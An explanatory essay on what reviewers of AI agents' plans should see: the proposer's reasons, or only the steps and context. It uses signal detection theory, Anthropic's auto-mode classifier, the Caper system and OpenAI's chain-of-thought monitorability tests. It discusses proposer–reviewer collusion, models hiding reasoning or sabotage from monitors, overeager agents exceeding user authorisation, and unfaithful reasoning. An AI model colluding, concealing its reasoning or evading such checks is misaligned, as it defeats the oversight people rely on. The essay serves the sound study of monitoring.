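# Blind or informed: what reviewers of AI-proposed plans should be shown

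## What a plan reviewer can be shown

Plan review is a check on AI systems that act on people's behalf. Before such a system carries out a plan, a second AI system or a person reads the plan and approves or rejects it. Some companies already use a reviewer of this kind for their coding agents, which are language models that write software and run commands with little supervision. The reviewer could be shown only the list of steps, or everything, including the first system's reasons for its plan and its stated confidence. Forensic laboratories, breast-screening programmes and scientific journals faced versions of this choice long before language models existed. The choice is hard because a proposer's reasons can help a reviewer judge the plan but can also lead the reviewer to approve a bad one.

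Here, the proposer is the AI system that produces a plan and asks for approval, and the reviewer is the person or AI system that approves, rejects or ranks it.

### The database plan

Suppose an AI agent proposes to move a company's customer database from an old server to a new one over a weekend. It would block changes to the database on Friday night, copy the records across, check that both copies hold the same number of records, point the company's programs at the new server on Saturday, and delete the old copy on Sunday night.

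Most of this is easy to undo. If the switch goes wrong on Saturday, the programs can go back to the old server. But nobody can undo the deletion unless another copy exists, and a reviewer who approves the whole plan approves the deletion too.

The steps look sensible, but they don't settle whether the plan is a good one. Perhaps a billing program that runs once a month still reads from the old server. Perhaps the user asked for the move and never asked for anything to disappear. A reviewer might receive any of the following:

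| What the reviewer could receive | In the database example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The steps | Block changes, copy, compare, switch, delete | The plan itself |
| The user's request | "Move the customer database to the new server this weekend" | Context |
| The state of the systems | Free space on the new server, date of the last backup, programs that still use the old server | Context |
| The proposer's reasons | Two copies cost money, and staff might edit the wrong one | Rationale |
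| The proposer's reasoning text | What the model wrote to itself while it worked out the order of the steps | Rationale |
| The proposer's stated confidence | "95% sure that no records will be lost" | Rationale |
| The proposer's identity | Which model wrote the plan, and whether the reviewer is a copy of it | Neither |

Researchers call the reasoning text a chain of thought. It counts as rationale here, although it can contain doubts that the proposer left out of its final argument for the plan.

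### Why the reviewer stands apart

Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed dividing planning and action among separate AI systems. Much writing on AI safety has instead pictured one powerful agent that plans internally and then acts, so people first see the plan when it is already being carried out. In Drexler's open agency model, some systems generate competing plans on request, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps with a budget and a schedule. Most plans are discarded. People make the final choice with advice from AI systems, an arrangement Drexler keeps in his more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. For the database, several models would each draft a migration, critics would look for faults, an engineer would choose a draft, and an agent with access to only those two servers would carry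 it out.

Drexler does not assume that any single system in this arrangement deserves trust, so it matters a lot that the evaluators are independent of the proposers. An evaluator that accepts everything the proposer says provides no independent check. Evaluator and proposer might also collude against the people they serve. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier, including having few participants, similar participants and free communication between them, and says that large numbers, diversity and narrow channels of communication make it harder. He argues from incentives and offers no experimental support.

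Drexler's model describes roles, and one large AI model could fill all of them. His follow-up essay, *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, adds that similar roles may need only different prompts. If a company used one AI model as both proposer and reviewer to save money, the roles would be separate but the participants would be nearly identical, which Drexler himself lists as a condition that helps collusion.

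Independence also doesn't settle what the evaluator should read. Drexler doesn't want to withhold the proposer's rationale, even though it is a channel of communication from proposer to reviewer. In a footnote to his original essay, he calls poorly explained plans "good candidates for rejection", and in a reply to a reader of the follow-up he wrote that evaluation should favour proposals whose explanations "stand up under scrutiny". On this view, an evaluator can read the proposer's explanation and stay independent, provided it tests what it reads. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers do that.

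### Context and rationale

Blind review means review without the proposer's rationale. In other fields, "blind" often means that the reviewer doesn't know who did the work. A blind reviewer of the database plan might still know which model wrote it, and might or might not have the backup log, so anyone using the term has to specify what else the reviewer isn't shown. In informed review, the reviewer sees the rationale from the start. In staged disclosure, the reviewer first records a judgment, then receives further information in a fixed order and may revise the judgment on the record. For the database plan, the reviewer could write down a verdict based on the steps, the request and the state of the systems, and only then read the proposer's reasons.

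All three definitions depend on distinguishing context from rationale. Context is the facts that the plan must respect, whoever supplies them. Rationale is the proposer's case for its plan, including its assurances. For example, the fact that a billing program reads from the old server is context, while the claim that the old copy is a needless expense is rationale.

Proposers tend to mix facts with conclusions. In the sentence "The record counts match, so the old copy is safe to delete," the match is a fact that the reviewer can confirm from the comparison log. The claim that deletion is safe is a conclusion, and a doubtful one, since two databases can hold equal numbers of records with different contents. A blind review can keep the log and drop the sentence. Roughly, reviewers can be shown a statement if they could check it without taking the proposer's word for it. A plain description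 of what a step does ("this command also removes the backups stored in the same folder") meets that standard and belongs with the plan. Some of what Drexler means by a well-explained plan is probably of this sort.

Who supplies the context also matters. If the proposer summarizes the systems, it chooses which facts to include, and it will leave out the billing program if it never noticed it. A reviewer who gets the request directly from the user and the system state directly from the servers doesn't depend on what the proposer noticed.

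Experimenters can make the same separation. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language-model judges a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and changed only the explanation that came with the answer. Any change in the verdicts therefore comes from the explanation. A test that removed the explanation and the picture together could not separate their effects.

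### How to score a reviewer

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of bad plans they approve, and their false-rejection rate is the share of good plans they reject. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. Heeger's lecture notes, *Signal Detection Theory*, give an example of relying on one rate. A commission in Boston reviewed 10,000 medical cases and found 100 that doctors had handled very badly. Only 20 of those 100 led to a lawsuit. Ralph Nader and others concluded that patients sue too little, but that doesn't follow until someone counts the lawsuits in the other 9,900 cases.

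Signal detection theory converts the two error rates into two other numbers, discriminability and criterion. It assumes that the reviewer forms an overall impression of how sound each plan is and approves the plan if that impression is above some threshold. Good plans make a better impression on average, but some bad plans look fine and some good ones look odd. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad plans, measured in units of the spread within each group. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. At c = 0 the reviewer leans toward neither approval nor rejection, and a lower c means more approvals.

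Heeger illustrates the difference with two equally well-trained doctors who look at the same scan. One fears missing a tumour and the other fears needless surgery, so they have the same d′ but a different c, and they give different answers from the same information.

The formulas are:

d′ = z(correct rejection rate) − z(false-rejection rate)

c = ½[z(correct rejection rate) + z(false-rejection rate)]

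The correct rejection rate is the share of bad plans that the reviewer rejects, or 100% minus the miss rate. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Cai and colleagues use the formulas in this form. They are equivalent to those in a standard guide, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), which start from the share of signals that an observer reports and the share of false alarms. Here a good plan is the signal and approval is the report. A "miss" here is a bad plan that the reviewer approves, which the textbooks would call a false alarm. In the textbooks, a miss is a signal that the observer failed to report.

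Suppose a reviewer reads 100 good plans and 100 bad ones without the rationales, and rejects 84 of the bad plans and 16 of the good ones. The same reviewer then reads another 200 plans of the same quality with the rationales, and rejects 69 of the bad ones and 7 of the good ones. The figures are invented, but the second pair comes from curves that Stanislaw and Todorov use as an illustration. The last row of the table adds a reviewer who has actually become better at telling good plans from bad ones.

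| Reviewer | Miss rate | False-rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rationale | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.0 | 0 |
| More lenient, no better or worse at telling plans apart | 30.9% | 6.7% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Better at telling plans apart | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.5 | 0 |

For the first row, z(84.1%) is 1 and z(15.9%) is −1, so d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = 0. For the second, z(69.1%) is 0.5 and z(6.7%) is −1.5, so d′ is again 2 and c = (0.5 − 1.5)/2 = −0.5. The rationale didn't help this reviewer distinguish good plans from bad ones. It made the reviewer more willing to approve both, and the miss rate nearly doubled. When a rationale does help the reviewer tell plans apart, both error rates can fall, as in the last row.

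Overall accuracy hides the difference. With equal numbers of good and bad plans, the reviewer without the rationale is 84% accurate and the lenient reviewer is 81% accurate. If bad plans are rare, the lenient reviewer is more accurate. Among 1,000 plans of which 50 are bad, the reviewer without the rationale approves about 8 bad plans and turns down about 151 good ones, for an accuracy of 84%. The lenient reviewer approves about 15 bad plans and turns down about 63 good ones, for an accuracy of 92%. A company that tracked only accuracy would consider the rationale a success, even though one of the extra bad plans approved might delete the only copy of the customer records.

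How strict a reviewer should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, which can vary within a single plan. A lenient reviewer is fine for the copying and switching steps of the migration, which anyone can reverse, but a strict one is better for the deletion. This fits Drexler's preference for plans that go forward in increments, since the company could approve the move now and leave the deletion for a separate decision. Instructions can also change how strict a reviewer is. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they could tell the guilty from the innocent.

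d′ is free of the reviewer's leaning only if the impressions of good plans and of bad plans both follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal-spread assumption as particularly suspect. It can be tested only if reviewers give graded verdicts, say from "certainly reject" to "certainly approve", which is a reason to ask for them instead of a plain approve or reject. Perfect scores cause a different problem, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual repair replaces a perfect score on n plans with (n − 0.5)/n. A reviewer who catches all 20 bad plans in a test then gets 97.5%, and one who catches all 100 in a longer test gets 99.5%, so two perfect records yield different values of d′. This is a reason to treat results from small tests with some suspicion.

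*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) already applies this framework to people who supervise AI systems and must detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. For plan review, the question is how each way of showing the plan affects d′ and c, and people take one of three positions. Advocates of blind review want the reviewer to judge the steps against the context alone, because a well-made case for a bad plan can win approval that the plan doesn't deserve. Advocates of informed review want the reviewer to see the proposer's reasons from the start, because they can reveal a mistake or an intention that the steps alone would not. Advocates of staged disclosure want the reviewer to record a verdict before seeing the reasons, so that the reviewer can still learn from them and others can see how the reasons changed the verdict.

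## The case for judging the plan without the proposer's reasons

The argument for blind review starts from the fact that the proposer writes the rationale and also needs the approval. In the database example, the proposer could tell the reviewer that two copies cost money and that the record counts match. It could also admit that it never looked for programs that run once a month. Only the first two remarks help get the plan approved, so most rationales will contain remarks like those.

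A proposer's reasons can mislead a reviewer even when the proposer is honest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the automatic reviewer in the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands what the user wants, tries to help, and goes further than the user would allow. A reviewer won't find any hostile reasoning in such a case, and the reasons that persuaded the agent will probably sound fine to the reviewer too. A proposer presumably drops most of the plans it can't justify, so the bad plans that reach a reviewer tend to come with decent reasons.

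A statement is evidence for a plan only if it turns up more often with good plans than with bad ones. Suppose 95 plans in 100 are good, so the odds that a plan is good are 19 to 1, and that 90% of good plans and 85% of bad ones come with an assurance that the backups are in place. Reading the assurance multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, and the chance that the plan is bad drops from 5% to about 4.7%. A reviewer who relaxes much more than that will approve more plans of both kinds, which lowers the criterion c and leaves the sensitivity d′ roughly the same. If proposers learn to attach the assurance to every plan, it will no longer be evidence.

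The calculation covers only claims that the reviewer doesn't check. If the reviewer opens the backup log and finds Friday's copy, the log is the evidence, and a blind reviewer could have read the log too.

### Effects do not depend on the argument

Deleting the old database removes the same records whatever reason the proposer gives. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to coding agents. In their example, a user asks an agent to remove temporary build files and recompile a program, and the agent proposes the same short command in two project folders. The command deletes only the temporary files in one folder, but in the other it also deletes the source code and its history, because a file in each folder determines what the command removes. A reviewer who reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart, and a sincere explanation from an agent that never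 opened that file wouldn't help.

The Caper system first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and records what changed. A language model then reads a short report of the effects and allows or blocks the command. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the workspace.

To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks, in which a tool does what the user asked but also damages a file the user never mentioned. Each task has a safe twin with the same files, request and command, but a harmless tool. They then varied what the same reviewing model could read:

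| What the reviewer read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

When the reviewer didn't see the effects, more text reduced harm, but it also blocked more harmless commands. When it saw the effects, it did very well on the command alone and slightly worse with the dialogue added. This difference is weak evidence, since each configuration ran each task once and the gap is one harmed task against eight. The dialogue also mixes the user's request and the outputs of earlier commands with what the agent wrote, so the experiment can't isolate the influence of the agent's reasons.

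Another reason for caution about the bottom row is that the damage in these tasks always falls on a file unrelated to the request, so a reviewer can recognise it without reading the request. Often that isn't possible because, as Wu and colleagues point out, deleting the same files can be what one user asked for and a disaster for another. Their evidence supports showing the reviewer the effects, but the reviewer still needs the request to judge whether those effects are acceptable.

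One of their cases closely resembles the database plan. A user asked an agent to migrate a database with a named command, which also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the reviewer blocked the command because data was disappearing without a backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration step. Claude Code's reviewer, which judges the text of commands, allowed the original command, although Wu and colleagues ran it with a different model from the one Anthropic uses.

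A company can't always see a plan's effects before carrying it out. Caper can undo changes inside its container but can't recall a message that has already left it, so Wu and colleagues switch the network off. Rehearsing the weekend migration on a copy of the database would reveal dropped tables, but probably not a billing program that connects on the first of the month.

### When two checks fail together

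The proposer checks its plan before submitting it, and then the reviewer checks it. Suppose each check misses a share p of flawed plans. For each flawed plan, let M₁ be 1 if the proposer misses the flaw and 0 if it catches it, and define M₂ the same way for the reviewer. The joint miss rate, the share of flawed plans that both miss, is the average of M₁ × M₂ over all flawed plans.

That average equals the product of the two separate averages, p², plus the covariance of M₁ and M₂. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, and each standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). So:

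joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1−p)

If two checks each miss 20% of flaws (p = 0.2), both miss the same flaw 4% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 12% when ρ = 0.5, and 20% when ρ = 1, so at ρ = 1 the second check adds nothing. The same logic applies to two radiologists who read the same mammogram.

The only flawed plans the reviewer receives are those the proposer's check missed, and it misses a share p + ρ(1−p) of them. With p = 20% and ρ = 0.5, that share is 60%. A company could test its reviewer on a random set of flawed plans, measure a miss rate of 20%, and then find that it misses 60% of the flawed plans the proposer actually submits.

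Reading the proposer's case can raise ρ even if the reviewer's own ability stays the same. Suppose the proposer checked one week of connection logs and concluded that no program still uses the old server. A reviewer who starts from the logs might look at a whole year and find that the billing program still uses it, but one who reads the proposer's conclusion first might accept it and move on, and will then be wrong exactly when the proposer is.

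If the reviewer takes the proposer's word on a share w of plans and checks the rest independently, the joint miss rate is wp + (1−w)p², or p² + wp(1−p). This is the earlier formula with w in place of ρ, so ρ = 0.5 describes a reviewer who takes the proposer's word half the time. The reviewer's overall miss rate is still p, so testing the reviewer alone wouldn't show the increase in joint misses.

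The size of w depends on the reviewer. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) studied language models that passed their rationales to other models, which verified the answers. Corrupting the rationale affected some verifiers more than others. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, changed its assessment of the support for an answer in only 2–8% of cases. The study suggests that such a verifier may work out the support independently from the evidence. Withholding the rationale from a reviewer like that would prevent few errors, but would also do little harm.

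### A reviewer that doesn't read the agent's prose

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic feared that people had stopped paying attention. In its later study of 1,053 paid testers, most approved a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode, introduced in 2026, gives the decision to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each action before it runs. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable automatic reviewer.

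Read-only lookups and ordinary edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through it in two stages. The first stage is instructed to lean towards blocking and gives a yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action, the second stage rereads the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

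At launch, the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other operations the agent asks to run. Anthropic removed everything else the agent wrote, including its descriptions of the tool calls, along with the tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages. The company calls the classifier "reasoning-blind by design".

Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. It removes tool results because outsiders can plant instructions in files and web pages, and those instructions could steer the classifier. But without tool results, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search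 result or made it up.

In the terms used for the database plan, the prose is rationale and the tool results are mostly context. Auto mode therefore hides some facts as well as the argument, for a reason that has little to do with how persuasive the proposer is.

The user's messages remain because the classifier has to decide whether the user authorised the action. It treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the shared history of the code, but a direct request to do so does. In the database example, "move the customer database to the new server this weekend" would cover the copy and the switch but not the deletion on Sunday night.

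### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real actions by Claude Code when used by Anthropic employees, and it was used to measure how often the classifier blocked harmless work. The second was 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data out of the company.

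| Test set | Measure | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False-rejection rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks, about 810 of 850 in the first set, but it lets more dangerous actions through. In signal detection theory, a higher d′ means better discrimination between good and bad plans, and a lower c here means more willingness to approve. If the first two rows stand for good and bad plans, d′ rises from about 2.9 for the first stage to about 3.6 for the full pipeline, while c falls from about 0.1 to about −0.9. The reasoning stage therefore both tells the two kinds of action apart better and approves much more readily.

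The 17% figure is the most relevant one, but it is based on a small sample with about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also collected these actions from its own staff's sessions, and other users may ask for different things. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and measured a miss rate of 81.0% overall and 70.3% on the actions that the classifier actually reviewed. They say these figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

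These numbers all describe the same blind design, so they don't show what the classifier gains from being blind. Anthropic tested that by changing what the classifier saw. When it added the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. With only the tool calls to go on, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic kept the design that shows the user's messages and the tool calls. It published no figures for the two alternatives, so the size of either effect is unknown.

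The first comparison is the closest thing in this deployment to a test of blind review, but it is seriously flawed as one because Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results together. The drop in performance could come from the prose, the tool results, or the length of the transcript. Anthropic suggests that shorter transcripts are easier to read and also leave less room for the agent's framing. A cleaner test would try all four combinations of including or omitting the prose and the tool results, and report both error rates for each.

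The second comparison is more informative. Removing the user's messages took away context and made the classifier stricter and less useful as a result. A reviewer needs the user's request far more than the proposer's argument.

The classifier's misses complicate a simple version of the argument. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about consent. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as a standing one. The agent's prose didn't contribute to these errors, because the classifier never read it. An honest agent might have admitted that the user never mentioned the history, while an overeager one might have explained why the user obviously meant it. Anthropic didn't test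 the prose separately, so it's unknown whether reading it would have helped.

Anthropic has since improved the classifier mostly by giving it more facts. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic responded by giving the classifier information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate across Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic added data-handling rules in the same round, so the added facts may not explain all of the improvement.

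Blind review also needs those facts to come from the system, with the agent's argument left out. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier without letting the agent summarise it.

Auto mode is imperfect evidence for plan review because it judges one action at a time, while a plan reviewer has to judge how the steps fit together. Anthropic also still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include changes to the customer database.

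### Models that share their training

Withholding the rationale doesn't make the proposing and reviewing models independent. If both learned from similar text that matching record counts mean a good copy, both will accept a bad copy whose counts match.

The evidence for shared errors is fairly strong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both answer a question wrongly. This agreement was substantially higher among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of which of two outputs is better, and found about as much correlation between judges from different providers as between judges from the same one. The two studies differ on how much changing providers helps, perhaps because they used different tasks.

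A different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster alternative, and found that both tended to make the same mistakes. The paper lists several possible causes, including shared training and unwritten grading conventions, but says its data can't separate them.

Adding reviewers can't fix a blind spot they all share. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) proves a version of this for networks of models that check each other's claims. If 10% of claims are wrong and a fifth of those fall in a blind spot that all the checkers share, 2% of claims stay wrong no matter how many such checkers take part.

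So blind review can't bring ρ down to zero, but it can lower it. Suppose that on a share s of plans the reviewer would reach the proposer's verdict anyway because of shared training, and that on the others it takes the proposer's word with probability w if it reads the rationale. Then ρ = s + (1−s)w with the rationale and ρ = s without it. For the invented values p = 0.2, s = 0.3 and w = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 14.4% with the rationale and 8.8% without it, compared with 4% for fully independent checks. The benefit shrinks as s grows and disappears at s = 1.

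The model assumes that w doesn't depend on s, which may make informed review look better than it is. If the reviewer is a copy of the proposer, it reads reasons that have already convinced the same AI, so they may convince it again.

*VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a model can usefully verify its own earlier work, with no change to its weights, because the verifying copy has a narrower task, can compare several attempts that disagree, and can look up a source or redo a calculation to settle a particular claim. The proposer of the database plan had to design a whole migration. A second copy of the same model, given the request and the logs and asked only what the plan destroys, would have a better chance of finding the billing program. *VeriHarness* adds that shared blind spots can persist if nobody examines the relevant claim or the evidence can't settle it.

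Blind approval also allows a separate system to read the proposer's reasoning. Anthropic treats its classifier as a complement to such monitoring of the agent's chain of thought. The classifier can block a harmful action even when the model hides its intentions, and the monitor can catch a model whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning shows what it is trying to do.

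## The case for showing the reviewer the proposer's reasons

Blind review works when the reviewer can learn everything important about a plan without the proposer's help. The case for informed review starts with plans where the reviewer can't, because the proposer knows something the reviewer doesn't.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the name "informed oversight" to the problem of rewarding an AI agent for good actions when the agent knows more than its overseer about what makes an action good. In his first example, the agent's task is to make original art. An agent that has seen far more pictures than its overseer could copy an obscure one, and an overseer who has never seen the source would reward the copy as if it were new, however closely they examined it. If copying is easier than inventing, the rewards will teach the agent to copy. Christiano later discussed an agent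 that defends a computer system against attackers, and argued that the overseer needs to know what the agent knows.

*Informed oversight*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent A that takes an action and an agent B that scores it. The score is a sound basis for rewarding A if A, with everything it knows, can't predict whether B will score an action too high or too low. If A can predict this, it will get more reward by choosing actions that B overrates.

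The same gap affects a reviewer who approves plans. In the database example, suppose that keeping the old copy for another month costs $10,000, and that deleting it while some program still needs it costs $1 million. The reviewer thinks there is a 0.5% chance that such a program exists, so deletion has an expected loss of $5,000 and looks cheaper. The proposer saw the billing program in the connection logs and would put the chance at 90%, for an expected loss of $900,000. The figures are invented, but they show how a reviewer can reason correctly from the information it has and still approve a terrible plan.

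An advocate of blind review would give the reviewer the logs instead of the proposer's reasons, which works if the reviewer finds the right line. But a year of connection logs could run to millions of lines, and a remark from the proposer about an unfamiliar program that connects once a month would lead the reviewer straight to it. Some things aren't in any log, such as which checks the proposer skipped or what it wanted the deletion to achieve.

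*Informed oversight* describes one attempted solution, in which B sees A's thought processes as well as its action, so that B can use all the information A has. But B must then understand something about how A's mind works. Language models have made this easier because they write much of their reasoning in ordinary language.

This argument applies much better to the proposer's doubts than to its assurances, which tend to come with good and bad plans alike. Suppose that 5% of plans are bad, and that the proposer's reasoning contains an admission, such as a note that the user never asked for the deletion, in 30% of bad plans and 1% of good ones. A reviewer who reads an admission should raise the chance that the plan is bad from 5% to 61%, while a reviewer who reads the reasoning and finds none should lower it only to 3.6%. Such admissions probably appear more often in the chain of thought than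 in the proposer's final case for its plan, so the strongest version of informed review would include the chain of thought.

### Monitors that read the reasoning

A monitor is a language model that reads a record of another model's work and flags misconduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its current flagship model, gives the company's latest measurements of how much monitors gain from the chain of thought. In each test, a model does a task and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. OpenAI compares three monitors that all see the task. The first also reads the chain of thought, the second instead reads the actions, their results and the final output, and the third reads everything.

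In some tests, OpenAI changes the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer. On maths problems with few possible solutions, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. On coding tasks, it has to say whether the model cheated to get a high score. OpenAI released most of these tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) so that other developers could report the same measurements.

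OpenAI scores monitors with g-mean², the share of misconduct that a monitor catches times the share of innocent cases that it passes. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it passes no innocent cases. The score mixes the two quantities that signal detection theory separates. The three invented reviewers from the start, with a d′ of 2, 2 and 2.5, would score 0.71, 0.64 and 0.80, so the lenient reviewer scores below the neutral one although both tell good plans from bad equally well.

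Monitors that could read the chain of thought, with or without the actions, did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. Those that could read it generally did better when it was longer. OpenAI plots the scores against length, so the gap can't be reduced to a single number.

The gap also depends on the kind of misconduct. OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are often obvious enough for an action-only monitor to flag. Subtler misconduct can look the same as an honest mistake. Suppose the database plan compares only the number of records in the two copies. A reviewer who sees only the commands can't tell whether the proposer thought a fuller comparison was unnecessary or had already run one and seen it fail. The proposer's reasoning might show which.

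Reasoning is a poor substitute for the actions, however. In a separate set of tests, OpenAI instructed agents to carry out and conceal sabotage alongside a normal coding task. Monitors with access to the actions detected the sabotage significantly better than monitors that read only the chain of thought. This evidence supports giving a reviewer the reasoning in addition to the plan and its context.

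This is still indirect evidence about plan review, because the monitors mostly judged work that was already done and the chain of thought they read wasn't addressed to them. The results may not carry over to a justification that the proposer writes to win approval.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind have measured something closer to what Christiano's argument requires. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, they had a language model grade chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). The chains of thought that several leading models wrote for difficult benchmarks scored high. The method measures what models write by default, and the researchers say it can't replace tests on models that deliberately evade monitors.

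### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that, at most lengths of reasoning, monitors scored lower on Astra than on Sol when they read the chain of thought, and significantly lower when they read everything. Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought, sometimes almost empty ones, and leaves out evidence that a monitor needs. In some tests the gap mostly disappears when the two models' chains of thought are equally long. In others it remains because Astra gives a plausible reason for its answer without mentioning what OpenAI had changed to influence that answer.

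Action-only monitors scored higher on Astra than on its predecessor, Sol. Part of the difference is a real improvement, since in some tests Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. OpenAI attributes other parts to monitor errors on Sol's work. Reading the reasoning gave monitors a smaller advantage on Astra than on Sol.

A drop in these scores can be a statistical artefact. To find out whether a hint influences a model, OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. It used to keep every question where the hint appeared to have an effect, but about half of the questions with no effect pass that test by chance. Guan and colleagues traced an apparent decline in one earlier evaluation to this error. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to compute the score. OpenAI used the corrected method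 for Astra, so this error doesn't explain the decline in Astra's scores.

Astra also has much more control over how its reasoning looks. OpenAI gave models instructions about their chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with that much control might also be able to keep incriminating material out of its reasoning. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI told it to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that need long reasoning should remain easier to monitor. But Astra can also do many more tasks than earlier models without writing out any reasoning, and for those a reviewer would have only the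 actions.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also concludes that OpenAI needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

If a decline like this left admissions in 10% of bad plans instead of 30%, an admission would still be worth finding. But by the earlier calculation, reasoning without an admission would lower the chance that a plan is bad from 5% to only 4.6%.

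### Whether the text reflects the real reasons

Even a long chain of thought might not describe what produced the action. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer, and they disagree about how often it does.

One common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a line attributing one answer to a professor. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the professor in its reasoning, the reasoning counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three fairly small models, and the reasoning was unfaithful by this measure in at least 80% of the cases where the model switched.

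They argue that the test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, since any written summary of a model's computation leaves things out. When they drew 16 chains of thought for each question, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. For the other two models the chance stayed below 50%, and for hints in the form of markings or metadata, the extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention. They also found that a hint the model never mentioned could still influence its answer partly through the reasoning text.

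This defence does more for the model's reputation than for the reviewer. A reviewer usually gets one chain of thought, and a fact that the proposer left out for brevity is just as absent as one that it concealed. Guan and colleagues point out that some omissions are harmless, such as skipping the step 2 × 2 = 4 in long multiplication, because any monitor knows it too. For this reason OpenAI measures monitorability, meaning whether a monitor can work out what it needs to know, and cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects that. But if the proposer leaves out the billing program, the reviewer can't fill the gap from general knowledge.

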